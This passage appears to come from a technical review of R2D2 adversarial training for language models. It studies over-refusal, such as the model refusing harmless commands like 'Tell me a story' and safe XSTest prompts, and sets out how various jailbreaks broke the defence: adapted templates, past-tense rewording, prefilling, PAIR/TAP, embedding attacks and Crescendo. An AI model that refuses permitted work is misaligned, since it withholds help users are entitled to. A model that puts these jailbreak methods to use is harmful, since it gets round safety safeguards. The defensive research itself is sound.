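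Giving the loss terms equal weights does not guarantee that they have equal influence. If each token of a ten-token refusal has probability 0.5, the toward loss is 6.9 when summed over tokens but 0.69 when averaged. Fine-tuning code often averages, so an unweighted sum of the loss terms could favour either the refusal or the harmless conversations, depending on how the code handles length.

### How hard each loss pushes

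Differentiating the two losses with respect to the log-probabilities they act on gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}}{\partial \log p(t \mid x)} = \frac{p(t \mid x)}{1 - p(t \mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}}{\partial \log p(r \mid x)} = -1$$

Because training moves against the gradient, the away loss pushes log *p*(*t* | *x*) down with a strength of 9 when the target string has probability 0.9, but only about 0.01 when it has probability 0.01. The toward loss pushes log *p*(*r* | *x*) up with a constant strength of 1. The loss on harmless conversations has the same form as the toward loss, so it also pushes up the log-probability of each helpful reply with constant strength.

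By contrast, the gradient ascent that ruined Jain and colleagues' models always pushed down the log-probability of the harmful reply with a strength of 1.

The difference is easier to see in the logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Suppose the target is a single token with probability *p*. The derivative of log *p* with respect to that token's logit is 1 − *p*, so the away loss pushes the logit down with strength *p*, while plain gradient ascent pushes it down with strength 1 − *p*.

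| Probability of target | Away loss | Away push on log *p* | Away push on logit | Plain ascent's push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Plain gradient ascent pushes the harmful token's logit down hardest when the token's probability is already near zero, while the away loss pushes hardest when the attack is working. The toward loss's push on the logits also shrinks as it succeeds: for a one-token refusal, the push on that token's logit is 1 − *p*(*r* | *x*), which approaches zero as the refusal becomes certain.

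### Where the lost probability goes

The away loss contains no information about what the model should write instead. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises others. For a single-token target, the away loss pushes up the logit of every other token with a strength of

$$\frac{p\,q}{1-p}$$

where *q* is the other token's current probability. The most likely alternatives get the strongest push, whether or not they are safe.

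Suppose a suffix has made "Sure" 90% likely as the first token, with "Certainly" at 6%, "Sorry" at 1% and all other tokens at 3% combined. If the target is "Sure" and the refusal is "Sorry", the pushes on the logits are:

| First token | Probability | Away | Toward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1.80 |
| Certainly | 0.06 | +0.54 | −0.06 | +0.48 |
| Sorry | 0.01 | +0.09 | +0.99 | +1.08 |
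| All others | 0.03 | +0.27 | −0.03 | +0.24 |

The away loss alone pushes "Certainly" up six times as hard as "Sorry", so the model could stop opening with "Sure" and still comply using a different opening. Adding the toward loss gives "Sorry" the largest upward push and doubles the downward push on "Sure". The combined loss still pushes "Certainly" up at first, but later pushes it down as "Sure" becomes rare and the away loss fades.

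### A whole string or its separate tokens

Real target strings have many tokens, and the published away loss uses the probability of the whole string. Suppose a suffix makes each of 20 target tokens 90% likely, given the tokens before it. The whole string then has probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so its away loss is only 0.13, even though a model that always emits its most likely next token, as in HarmBench's tests, would write the whole target.

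A per-token version would apply the same formula to each token and take the average:

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\big) = -\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$$

The per-token loss would also push about three times as hard on each token's log-probability, with a strength of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for the whole-string loss. The gap widens for weaker attacks. If each token is 60% likely, the model still writes the whole target, but the string's probability is about 0.00004, so the whole-string loss has almost no gradient. The per-token loss in that case is 0.92.

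The model can also nearly eliminate the whole-string loss by making a single token unlikely. Suppose training cuts the probability of the first token from 0.9 to 0.01 and leaves the other 19 unchanged. The whole-string loss falls to about 0.001, but the per-token loss falls only from 2.30 to 2.19. A model trained on the whole-string loss could therefore learn to avoid the opening word but still comply if something else supplied it.

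A per-token loss would keep lowering the probability of the later tokens. That may give deeper protection, but many of those tokens are ordinary words from the restated request, and making them less likely could do some harm in other contexts.

### Training toward refusal only

The toward loss already limits the whole-string away loss. A reply cannot begin with both the target and the refusal, assuming neither string is the start of the other, so their probabilities sum to at most one. It follows that

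$$1 - p(t \mid x) \ge p(r \mid x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}$$

Any training that brings the toward loss close to zero also brings the away loss close to zero. The toward loss also penalizes the model in cases where the whole-string away loss has almost no gradient. For example, if the target's first token is 60% likely and the refusal starts with a different token, the refusal's probability is at most 0.4, so the toward loss is at least 0.92.

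The away loss can still speed up training when a suffix works very well, as it did for "Sure" in the example. But the published version does not change what the model must eventually learn on a given test case. This argument does not apply to a per-token away loss, because the toward loss does not constrain what follows a compliant opening.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, left the away loss out. They ran GCG during training and minimized

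$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid u)\big]$$

where each harmful request has its own refusal *r* and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is ordinary instruction tuning, and at α = 1 the model trains only on refusals. Dropping the away loss from R2D2's unweighted sum corresponds to α = 0.5, apart from a constant factor. Writing the weight explicitly makes the trade-off easier to tune, though the right value still depends on whether each loss is summed or averaged over tokens.

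Training the models only toward refusal made them more resistant to GCG suffixes in these experiments, so a defence can work without an explicit loss that pushes the model away from harmful responses. This result doesn't show whether adding such a loss would have helped.

### What happens when researchers add or remove a loss

Mazeika and colleagues trained one model with all three losses, so their results don't show how much each loss contributed. No published ablation appears to compare the away loss, the toward loss and the two combined while running GCG during training. The closest evidence comes from models trained on stored data.

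Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on harmful requests paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. Their refusal loss is similar to the toward loss, except that they inserted the first few tokens of the harmful reply before the refusal, so the model practised stopping partway through. To push the harmful reply down, they used negative preference optimization, or NPO:

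$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + \rho^\beta\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}}{\partial \log p(h \mid x)} = \frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}$$

Here ρ is the probability of the harmful reply *h* divided by its probability under a frozen reference model. At the paper's setting of β = 0.5, the push has a strength of 1 when both models give *h* the same probability, and 0.18 when *h* is 100 times less likely than under the reference model. Like R2D2's away loss, NPO pushes less as the harmful reply becomes less likely.

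However, NPO compares a reply's probability with its probability under the reference model, which matters for long replies. A 100-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.00003. R2D2's away loss, which depends on the probability of the whole string, would hardly push it lower, whereas NPO would start at full strength.

All of these runs also trained on ordinary instructions, with α = 0.2, so the harmless loss had four times the weight of the safety losses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few tokens of the model's reply.

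| Training | GCG, Llama | GCG, Gemma | Prefilling, Llama | Prefilling, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.7% | 19.0% | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| Refusal loss | 14.3% | 15.6% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Refusal loss and NPO | 9.3% | 10.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 14.8% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

Adding NPO to the refusal loss lowered GCG's success rate by five points on both models, about a third of what remained with the refusal loss alone. It made little difference to prefilling's success rate, which the refusal loss had already reduced most of the way. Refusals on XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, rose by about one point. Giving more weight to important refusal tokens such as "cannot" left GCG's success rate on Llama at 9.3% but lowered prefilling's to 3.4%.

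These results are some evidence that making harmful replies less likely helps when added to refusal training. They are weaker evidence about R2D2's away loss, because the models weren't trained on suffixes and NPO applies to a full harmful reply instead of a short opening. Zhao and colleagues also tried plain gradient ascent, which significantly damaged the model's performance, as it had for Jain and colleagues.

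DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains on the same pairs but only looks at how far the refusal has moved ahead of the harmful reply, compared with the reference model. A shared factor controls both pushes:

$$\frac{\rho_h^\beta}{\rho_r^\beta + \rho_h^\beta}$$

where ρ*ₕ* and ρ*ᵣ* are the probability ratios for the harmful reply and the refusal. The factor starts at 0.5. Once the refusal has become 100 times more likely and the harmful reply 100 times less likely, it is about 0.01 at β = 0.5, and training nearly stops. The refusal may still be far from certain at that point if it was very improbable to begin with.

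This could explain DPO's weaker results against prefilling. NPO alone performed more like DPO than like the refusal loss on those attacks, which fits the idea that making harmful responses less likely is not enough to produce reliable refusals. Preference losses can still be useful in adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed one that needs no separate harmless data, although it trains against perturbed embeddings.

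### Refusing everything

The loss on harmless conversations is the only one of R2D2's three that discourages blanket refusal.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested an objective that pulls the model toward its own replies instead of one fixed refusal, with no term pushing it away from harmful replies. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GCG and four other methods, and collected the prompts that worked. They then trained the model to respond to each attacked request as it had responded to the plain one, leaving out requests it had answered harmfully without an attack.

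The original model complied with 80% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words. After one round of training without a loss term on harmless UltraChat conversations, compliance fell to 1.2%. With that term, it fell to 40.4%, about half the original rate.

Further training made this worse. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran two more rounds with the harmless loss, attacking the updated model before each one. No attack then worked on the training requests, but the model complied with only 3.6% of the safe prompts. A likely reason is that UltraChat contains few requests that merely sound dangerous, so a model can keep its loss on those conversations low while refusing any request containing a suspicious word. R2D2 also uses UltraChat, but the comparison is rough because each setting had a single training run and R2D2 attacks the model before every weight update, not once per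 round.

### One refusal in the same words

Another disadvantage of training toward a fixed string is that it can make other refusals less likely, along with harmful replies. The toward loss is high for any reply other than *r*, including a good refusal in different words.

The models that Hu and colleagues trained show how far this can go. Their losses combine a plain log-probability for the harmful reply with a toward loss:

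$$\log p_\theta(h \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)$$

where δ is a perturbation of the prompt's embeddings. The first term has no lower limit, as in Jain and colleagues' failed version. To prevent the model from breaking down, Hu and colleagues added a penalty for changing its next-token probabilities on harmless data.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 replies from the Qwen2.5-14B version to harmful requests, and 99.66% were identical. The original model's most common reply made up 0.03% of its replies. When the Qwen2.5-14B version flatly refused safe prompts, it always wrote "Sorry, I can't do that."

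They also scored fixed texts under the trained and original models. After training, the average natural log-probability per token was 4.0 higher for the model's usual refusal, 45.5 lower for generic refusals and 105.8 lower for harmful replies, which made a typical harmful token about 10⁴⁶ times less likely. R2D2's away loss is bounded and would have almost stopped pushing long before that, so it may avoid some of this distortion. But the experiment did not separate the effects of the unbounded away term and the toward term, and either could have contributed to the collapse onto one reply.

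A low loss on fixed strings also does not determine how the model behaves on other strings. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always returns to a refusal after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model can set its next-token probabilities independently at every point in a reply. Real models share weights across those points, so refusal training may generalize, but a low loss does not guarantee this.

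The training generalized poorly in the Qwen model. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to continue, the model no longer refused directly. It mostly stopped early or repeated itself in a loop, and it complied in a minority of cases. The Llama version did a little better, explicitly refusing 16% of the time and complying 9% of the time after eight tokens. Broken text is safer than a harmful answer, but these results suggest that the models learned to open a reply with a refusal and learned little about how to recover from a bad start.

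Varying the wording of refusals may help. Labunets found that refusals with more diverse openings could be harder to remove by editing the model's activations. Nobody appears to have tried this in R2D2. It would only require drawing *r* from a set of refusals in the toward loss. The search would stay the same.

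## Breaking the trained model without a GCG suffix

Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 with attacks that nobody had designed specifically for it, and GCG succeeded on only 5.9% of HarmBench's requests. An attacker who knows that the model was trained on requests followed by GCG suffixes can try a different kind of attack. Researchers did this with the released weights in 2024 and 2025, and several of their attacks succeeded on nearly every request, while GCG kept failing.

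### An attack adapted to R2D2

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked R2D2 and other models with 50 requests from AdvBench. Their usual attack put the request into a handwritten template and added a 25-token suffix. A random search changed a few neighbouring tokens at a time and kept each change that made the reply more likely to start with a chosen word, such as "Sure". The search needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. It ran for up to 10,000 steps, with up to 10 restarts. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success.

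This attack mostly failed on R2D2. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to refuse prompts structured as a request followed by a suffix, so they tried a different structure that included an example of harmful compliance for the model to imitate.

| Attack on R2D2 | ASR, GPT-4 judge | ASR, phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| Usual template | 8% | 18% |
| Usual template and suffix search | 12% | 12% |
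| Adapted prompt | 90% | 86% |
| Adapted prompt and suffix search | 100% | 98% |

The adapted prompt worked on 45 of the 50 requests without any search. Searching for a suffix on the usual template raised the count only from four to six, even though the search started from suffixes that had worked on easier requests. Starting from such suffixes had raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-Chat-7B from 50% to 100%.

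Llama-2-Chat-7B did not share R2D2's weakness to the adapted prompt, which never worked by itself and reached a 76% success rate with a suffix search, less than the usual template. But Andriushchenko and colleagues also broke other models, reaching 100% on nearly all those they tried by fitting an attack to each one. They concluded that testing with even a large set of fixed attacks, like HarmBench's, can significantly overestimate robustness.

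### Ten attacks on the same model

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used R2D2 as a baseline for their own newer defence in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Circuit breakers train a model so that its activations during harmful text no longer resemble the original model's, which makes a harmful reply break down. The comparison was not independent, because Zou, Phan and their co-author Dan Hendrycks had also worked on HarmBench.

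They used HarmBench's requests and judge, and checked the judge's verdicts by hand. The undefended model is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, an ordinary chat model with some refusal training. The table is sorted by R2D2's relative reduction in ASR compared with that model.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Undefended | R2D2 | Relative difference | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimizes a suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% | −91% | 11.2% |
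| Multilingual | Translates the request | 34.1% | 4.7% | −86% | 7.3% |
| Human jailbreaks | Reuses handwritten prompts | 77.4% | 14.2% | −82% | 6.8% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves new prompts from handwritten ones | 93.4% | 21.1% | −77% | 0.0% |
| None | Sends the plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | −71% | 4.9% |
| Representation | Alters activations to suppress refusal | 73.7% | 30.7% | −58% | 6.2% |
| Prefilling | Writes the start of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | −51% | 4.9% |
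| Embedding | Optimizes input vectors instead of tokens | 92.1% | 46.3% | −50% | 15.7% |
| TAP-T | Reuses prompts from a tree search on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | −20% | 17.5% |
| PAIR | Has a second model rewrite the prompt after each refusal | 69.5% | 59.9% | −14% | 23.3% |

R2D2 had a lower ASR than the undefended model under every attack. But R2D2 did not start from that model, so the differences reflect all of its chat and refusal training as well as its training against suffixes.

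R2D2 resisted some readable attacks as well as gibberish ones. Most handwritten jailbreaks and AutoDAN prompts failed against it. These prompts usually keep the original request and surround it with other text, while PAIR and TAP often reword the request itself, which may be why R2D2 did so much worse against PAIR and TAP. PAIR's ability to adapt to the model's refusals cannot be the reason, because TAP-T reuses old prompts and did even better. Translation is an exception to the rewording explanation, because it rewords the whole request and R2D2 still refused or failed to answer.

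### Rewording the request

Rewording a harmful request as a question about the past is much simpler and also works. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests this way. They tried 20 versions of each request and counted it as a success if any version worked, then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

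| Judge | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| Llama-3 70B | 21% | 56% | 65% |
| Phrase matching | 34% | 79% | 87% |

Rewording raises the success rate under every judge, but the size of the increase varies. This may be because a question about the past invites a general historical answer, which some judges count as harmful compliance and others don't. Taking the best of 20 tries also raises the rates, although a single past-tense version had a 57% success rate on GPT-4o, compared with 1% for the plain request.

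The past tense had no special effect on R2D2. Two of the three judges gave the future tense a higher ASR than the past tense, whereas on every other model in the main comparison the future tense did worse with the GPT-4 judge. The rewording may work on R2D2 because it turns a command into a question, given how many commands Xhonneux and colleagues found in HarmBench's training data. None of these experiments tested this directly on R2D2.

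R2D2 also had the highest ASR of the eight models on plain requests, under both language-model judges. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say it had preference training before the adversarial training. But Mazeika and colleagues mention no such stage, and Zou, Phan and colleagues say the model had only supervised fine-tuning. A lack of preference training could partly explain the weak refusals.

### New tests in 2025

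*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) retested the released R2D2 model on 50 of HarmBench's standard requests. It compared existing attacks with a new one that also writes readable prompts. One language model writes a batch of prompts, and the attack ranks them by how probable the target string is after each one. A second model explains why some prompts did better, and a third uses the explanation to revise the instructions for the next batch.

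| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP-T | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 6% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

R2D2 was the hardest of the five models to break with GCG and the easiest to break with each of the readable attacks. The new attack needed 1,920 evaluations of the target string's probability per request, compared with 256,000 for GCG at its usual settings.

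PAIR's success rate on R2D2 had been 48% in HarmBench and 59.9% in the circuit-breakers paper, and the reason for the rise to 98% is unclear. A stronger model for writing the prompts does not explain it, since HarmBench had already used Mixtral for PAIR. Switching from Vicuna to the stronger Mixtral did raise PAIR's ASR from 20% to 66% when Sabbaghi and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B. The choice of requests may account for part of the rise, since Sabbaghi and colleagues used only standard requests, while HarmBench also has copyright requests, on which attacks succeed less often.

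The readable prompts also worked on models other than R2D2. Sabbaghi and colleagues used R2D2 as a stand-in for commercial models whose probabilities they could not read. When they tried all the prompts from a search against R2D2 on these models, at least one prompt worked for 90% of requests on GPT-4o, 66% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 14% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

However, this training method may not always produce narrow robustness. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports results from applying R2D2 to three small chat models. The table gives the ASR before and after R2D2. Crescendo is a multi-turn attack that begins with harmless messages and escalates gradually.

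| Attack | Danube3-500M | StableLM-2-1.6B | Danube3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% → 4.3% | 75.7% → 20.0% | 48.6% → 2.9% |
| GCG | 62.9% → 20.0% | 68.6% → 11.4% | 74.3% → 35.7% |
| PAIR | 72.9% → 10.0% | 84.3% → 34.3% | 87.1% → 18.6% |
| Simple adaptive attack | 35.7% → 0% | 80.0% → 0% | 30.0% → 0% |
| Crescendo | 37.1% → 34.3% | 45.7% → 45.7% | 47.1% → 45.7% |

PAIR's ASR fell by at least 50 points on all three models, much more than the ten-point gap in the circuit-breakers paper. This is the best evidence that training against suffixes can also help against readable attacks. But a model that had become more reluctant to answer anything would show a similar drop, and PAIR might do better with a stronger attacker. The 0% for the simple adaptive attack is also less impressive than it looks, because Andriushchenko and colleagues' usual template did poorly on R2D2 too until they changed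 it. Crescendo worked almost as well as before, so the training gave hardly any protection when the harmful request emerged over several messages.

### Did R2D2 learn to spot suffixes?

R2D2's robustness may be uneven because it learned to treat suffix-like text as a sign of an attack. Ge and colleagues had suspected something similar when GCG suffixes stopped working on their model. If this is right, a suffix should make R2D2 refuse more often. In Zou, Phan and colleagues' tests, R2D2 complied with 16.5% of plain requests and 7.8% of requests with a GCG suffix. The suffix made the undefended model comply more often.

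A more ordinary explanation for these numbers is that a suffix that fails to force compliance still adds noise to the prompt, which can disrupt the reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw very long suffixes lead models to answer some unrelated request. Attaching gibberish to harmless requests could help separate the two explanations, since a model that reacts to the gibberish itself would refuse those requests as well.

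Suffix-spotting cannot explain everything R2D2 learned, because the model also rarely complied with plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and translations, which contain no suffix. R2D2 training also does not always produce suffix-spotting. After this training, both Danube models complied more often with a GCG suffix than without one.

The evidence better fits a looser version of the explanation, that R2D2 learned to refuse prompts that resemble its training prompts, with or without a suffix. The probability of the target string supports this. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, so the compliant opening stayed unlikely. With Sabbaghi and colleagues' readable prompts, the same kind of loss fell to about zero. R2D2's away loss seems to have suppressed the compliant opening on prompts like those in the pool but left it easy to elicit on others.

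### Did it learn only how a refusal begins?

R2D2's away and toward losses act on the start of the reply, so the model may have learned little more than how to open with a refusal. If so, an attacker who supplies a compliant opening should get a harmful answer.

Prefilling tests this most directly. It raised R2D2's ASR from 16.5% to 46.9%, still far below the undefended model's 95.0%, so the refusal depended partly on the opening. In about half the cases R2D2 still gave no harmful answer, perhaps because it refused late or produced broken text of the kind that Akhondzadeh and colleagues saw in other adversarially trained models. The 46.9% is probably an underestimate, because Zou, Phan and colleagues used the same generic style of opening for every request and noted that more specific ones can work better.

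This explanation fits the other attacks less well. The adapted prompt led R2D2 to begin its answers with a word other than "Sure", which may have helped it avoid the trained refusal, but the prompt's structure had also changed. Sabbaghi and colleagues' prompts made the usual opening nearly certain, so they did not need an alternative. A shallow refusal can thus explain much of the weakness to prefilling, but PAIR and TAP seem to succeed by keeping the refusal from starting.

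### Did the harmful ability stay intact?

Zou, Phan and colleagues argue that refusal training and adversarial training leave a model's harmful internal states accessible to anyone who gets past the refusal. This is plausible for R2D2, which never trains on a full harmful answer and so puts little pressure on the model to lose the knowledge or skills needed to write one.

Two of the attacks in the circuit-breakers paper do not depend on finding the right words. Altering R2D2's activations raised its ASR from 16.5% with no attack to 30.7%. The embedding attack reached 46.3%, compared with 7.8% for GCG. GCG and the embedding attack both add something to the request and pursue the same target string. They differ in principle only because the embedding attack can use vectors that match no token. Inputs close to R2D2's training prompts could therefore still produce harmful replies, even where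 GCG could not find tokens that did so.

The embedding figures are likely too low for all the models in that comparison. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) found that the attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. After three changes, including sampling several replies per attack, its success rate reached 100% on both circuit-breaker models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna and the original Mistral-7B. R2D2 was not among the models listed, but there is little reason to expect that its figure would have stayed at 46.3%. The result also weakens the claim that circuit breakers remove the harmful ability that R2D2 leaves in place.

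These results don't measure the model's ability very well. HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt as a success even when the content is wrong, and Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that a perfect score from the GPT-4 judge does not guarantee a useful answer. An intact ability would explain why an attack only has to get past the refusal, but not why PAIR works and GCG does not, because the model could have that ability whether its refusals were broad or narrow.

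### A baseline against one kind of attack

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They reported smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, and suggested that training may need several kinds of attack. They offered R2D2 as a "strong baseline defense", and it met that standard.

R2D2 also kept its robustness to suffixes in the later tests. In 2024, its ASR under GCG was lower than that of the Mistral model with circuit breakers, and in 2025, GCG failed on all 50 requests. Zero successes in 50 would not be surprising even if the true rate were 6%, so the result is consistent with the 5.9% in HarmBench. The random search is a more informative test because R2D2 had never trained against it. The random search reached an ASR of only 12% with the usual template, which suggests that the robustness extends to suffixes from a different search algorithm.

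The later tests do less to support Mazeika and colleagues' other conclusion, that adversarial training "can confer broad robustness". R2D2 did better than undefended models across a fixed set of attacks, but attacks that restructured the prompt or reworded the request removed most of that advantage.

Defenders can fix a weakness they already know about by adding that kind of attack to the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals to 394 past-tense rewordings, mixed with ordinary conversations. When the refusals made up 5% of the data, the past-tense ASR fell from 74% to 0% on requests the model had not trained on, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%.

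## Lost helpfulness and the turn to continuous perturbations

The released R2D2 model resists GCG suffixes very well, but it also refuses many harmless requests. The researchers who measured this in 2024 and 2025 were mostly developing defences that take less computation. These defences make small changes to a model's internal vectors during training instead of searching for tokens. The comparisons with R2D2 help show whether training against suffixes has to make a model less helpful, and whether a defender needs the token search.

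### Harmless commands

While chatting with R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" To measure this, they wrote 40 harmless commands in the style of HarmBench's harmful ones, such as requests to explain the rules of soccer or how to bake a chocolate cake. R2D2 answered 17 of the 40, while Zephyr 7B, which has the same Mistral base, answered all of them.

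They saw the same pattern with a harmful request, which R2D2 refused when it was phrased as a command but answered when it was phrased as a polite question. Politeness was not a dependable attack, though. When they reworded HarmBench's requests politely, the attack success rate was 12.5% on R2D2 and 52.5% on Zephyr. Both figures may be too low, because the judge missed several harmful answers.

R2D2 also refuses harmless prompts that are not commands. In tests reported in *MixAT* (2025), a paper on a newer defence, R2D2 answered only 12 of the same 40 commands. It answered 33.6% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which are mostly questions, while Zephyr answered 98.8%. R2D2 therefore seems to react to alarming words as well as to the style of a request.

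### How the chat template changes the score

A chat model normally receives each prompt inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Researchers use the template when they test jailbreaks, but they usually leave it out of multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model can therefore look robust with the template and capable without it, even though users only ever use the model with the template.

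Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, about 5%, while Zephyr refused none.

*MixAT* reports scores for both settings. Adding the template lowered R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8%, but Zephyr's only from 56.2% to 55.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, R2D2 lost 10.8 points and Zephyr 4.3. ARC's usual scoring only compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so it can't detect a refusal. R2D2's larger loss there suggests the training also made the model worse at choosing answers inside the template.

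R2D2 can be useful in the setting where it is robust, but how useful depends heavily on how people phrase their requests. It slightly outscored Xhonneux and colleagues' own version of Zephyr on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers that they ran with the template. Their conclusion that R2D2 cannot be robust and useful to any meaningful degree at the same time is therefore too strong.

### Perturbing embeddings

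A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. GCG has to search over tokens because an attacker who types a prompt can only use the vectors that belong to real tokens. During training, a defender can change the vectors directly. Xhonneux and colleagues add a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding *e*ᵢ of each token in a harmful request and adjust it in small steps:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{\delta_i} \log p_\theta(t \mid e_1+\delta_1,\dots,e_n+\delta_n)\Big), \qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

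Each step is meant to make the harmful target string *t* more likely. The step size is α, and ε limits how far each embedding can move, which was 5% of the average embedding length for Mistral and 7.5% for Zephyr. After ten steps, the model is trained to refuse the perturbed request.

This method is called CAT, for continuous adversarial training. Like R2D2, it uses a toward loss, an away loss and harmless conversations from UltraChat. A second version, CAPO, uses a preference loss and no harmless conversations.

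Unlike tokens, embeddings can move in the direction the gradient gives, so the attack doesn't have to test candidate swaps. CAT's whole attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps. CAT can therefore start a new attack at every training step and needs no persistent pool.

R2D2's attack leaves the request unchanged and optimizes a suffix after it, while CAT's attack adds no tokens and shifts the embedding vectors of the request itself. The shifted vectors usually match no real token, so nobody could type the prompts that CAT trains on.

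Xhonneux and colleagues compared the resulting models on 40 HarmBench requests, using HarmBench's judge:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Zephyr with continuous training | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |

The paper labels the last model CAT in one place and CAPO in another. Its text gives 40% for PAIR on R2D2, but its table and chart both give 60%. Each percentage is also based on few requests.

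CAT used the harmful requests from R2D2's training data but still answers most harmless commands, so the many commands in that data cannot be the only reason R2D2 refuses harmless ones. However, testing only on harmless commands understates CAT's over-refusal. In *MixAT*, the released CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of the harmless commands but only 50.8% of XSTest prompts.

### Perturbing hidden activations

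Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturbed the activations inside the model. They hypothesised that the inner layers represent a prompt more abstractly, so training against changes there could remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they perturbed four layers spread through the network, only at the prompt's token positions, and also perturbed the embeddings.

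They trained the model with R2D2's toward and away losses and gave the attacker the same losses with the two replies swapped. The attack is therefore optimized to make the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely, whereas R2D2's search is optimized only to make the target string likely.

Xhonneux and colleagues had also tried R2D2's away loss, which shrinks as the harmful reply becomes unlikely. They could not get a model that was both robust and useful with that loss, so they used the plain log-probability with a cut-off. Since Sheshadri and colleagues got useful models with R2D2's loss, the difficulty probably came from other parts of the setup.

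Sheshadri and colleagues also ran R2D2 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with three random seeds, but not on Llama 3. With StrongREJECT as the judge, R2D2 cut GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 0.7%, while training only on perturbed embeddings cut it to 1.9%. The embedding model did better than R2D2 against PAIR (3.0% vs. 6.5%) and prefilling (4.3% vs. 7.3%). The version with perturbed activations matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of the paper's measures.

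On harmless requests, training against suffixes with R2D2 reduced this model's helpfulness only slightly, and no more than ordinary refusal training did. The team had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones. The original Llama 2 model answered 97.6% of these, compared with 93.8% after R2D2, 93.6% after refusal training with no attack, and 96.2% after training with perturbed activations.

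### Removing the refusal feature

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* proposes a method, ReFAT, that needs no search. It relies on a difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, called the refusal feature:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} a_\ell(x)$$

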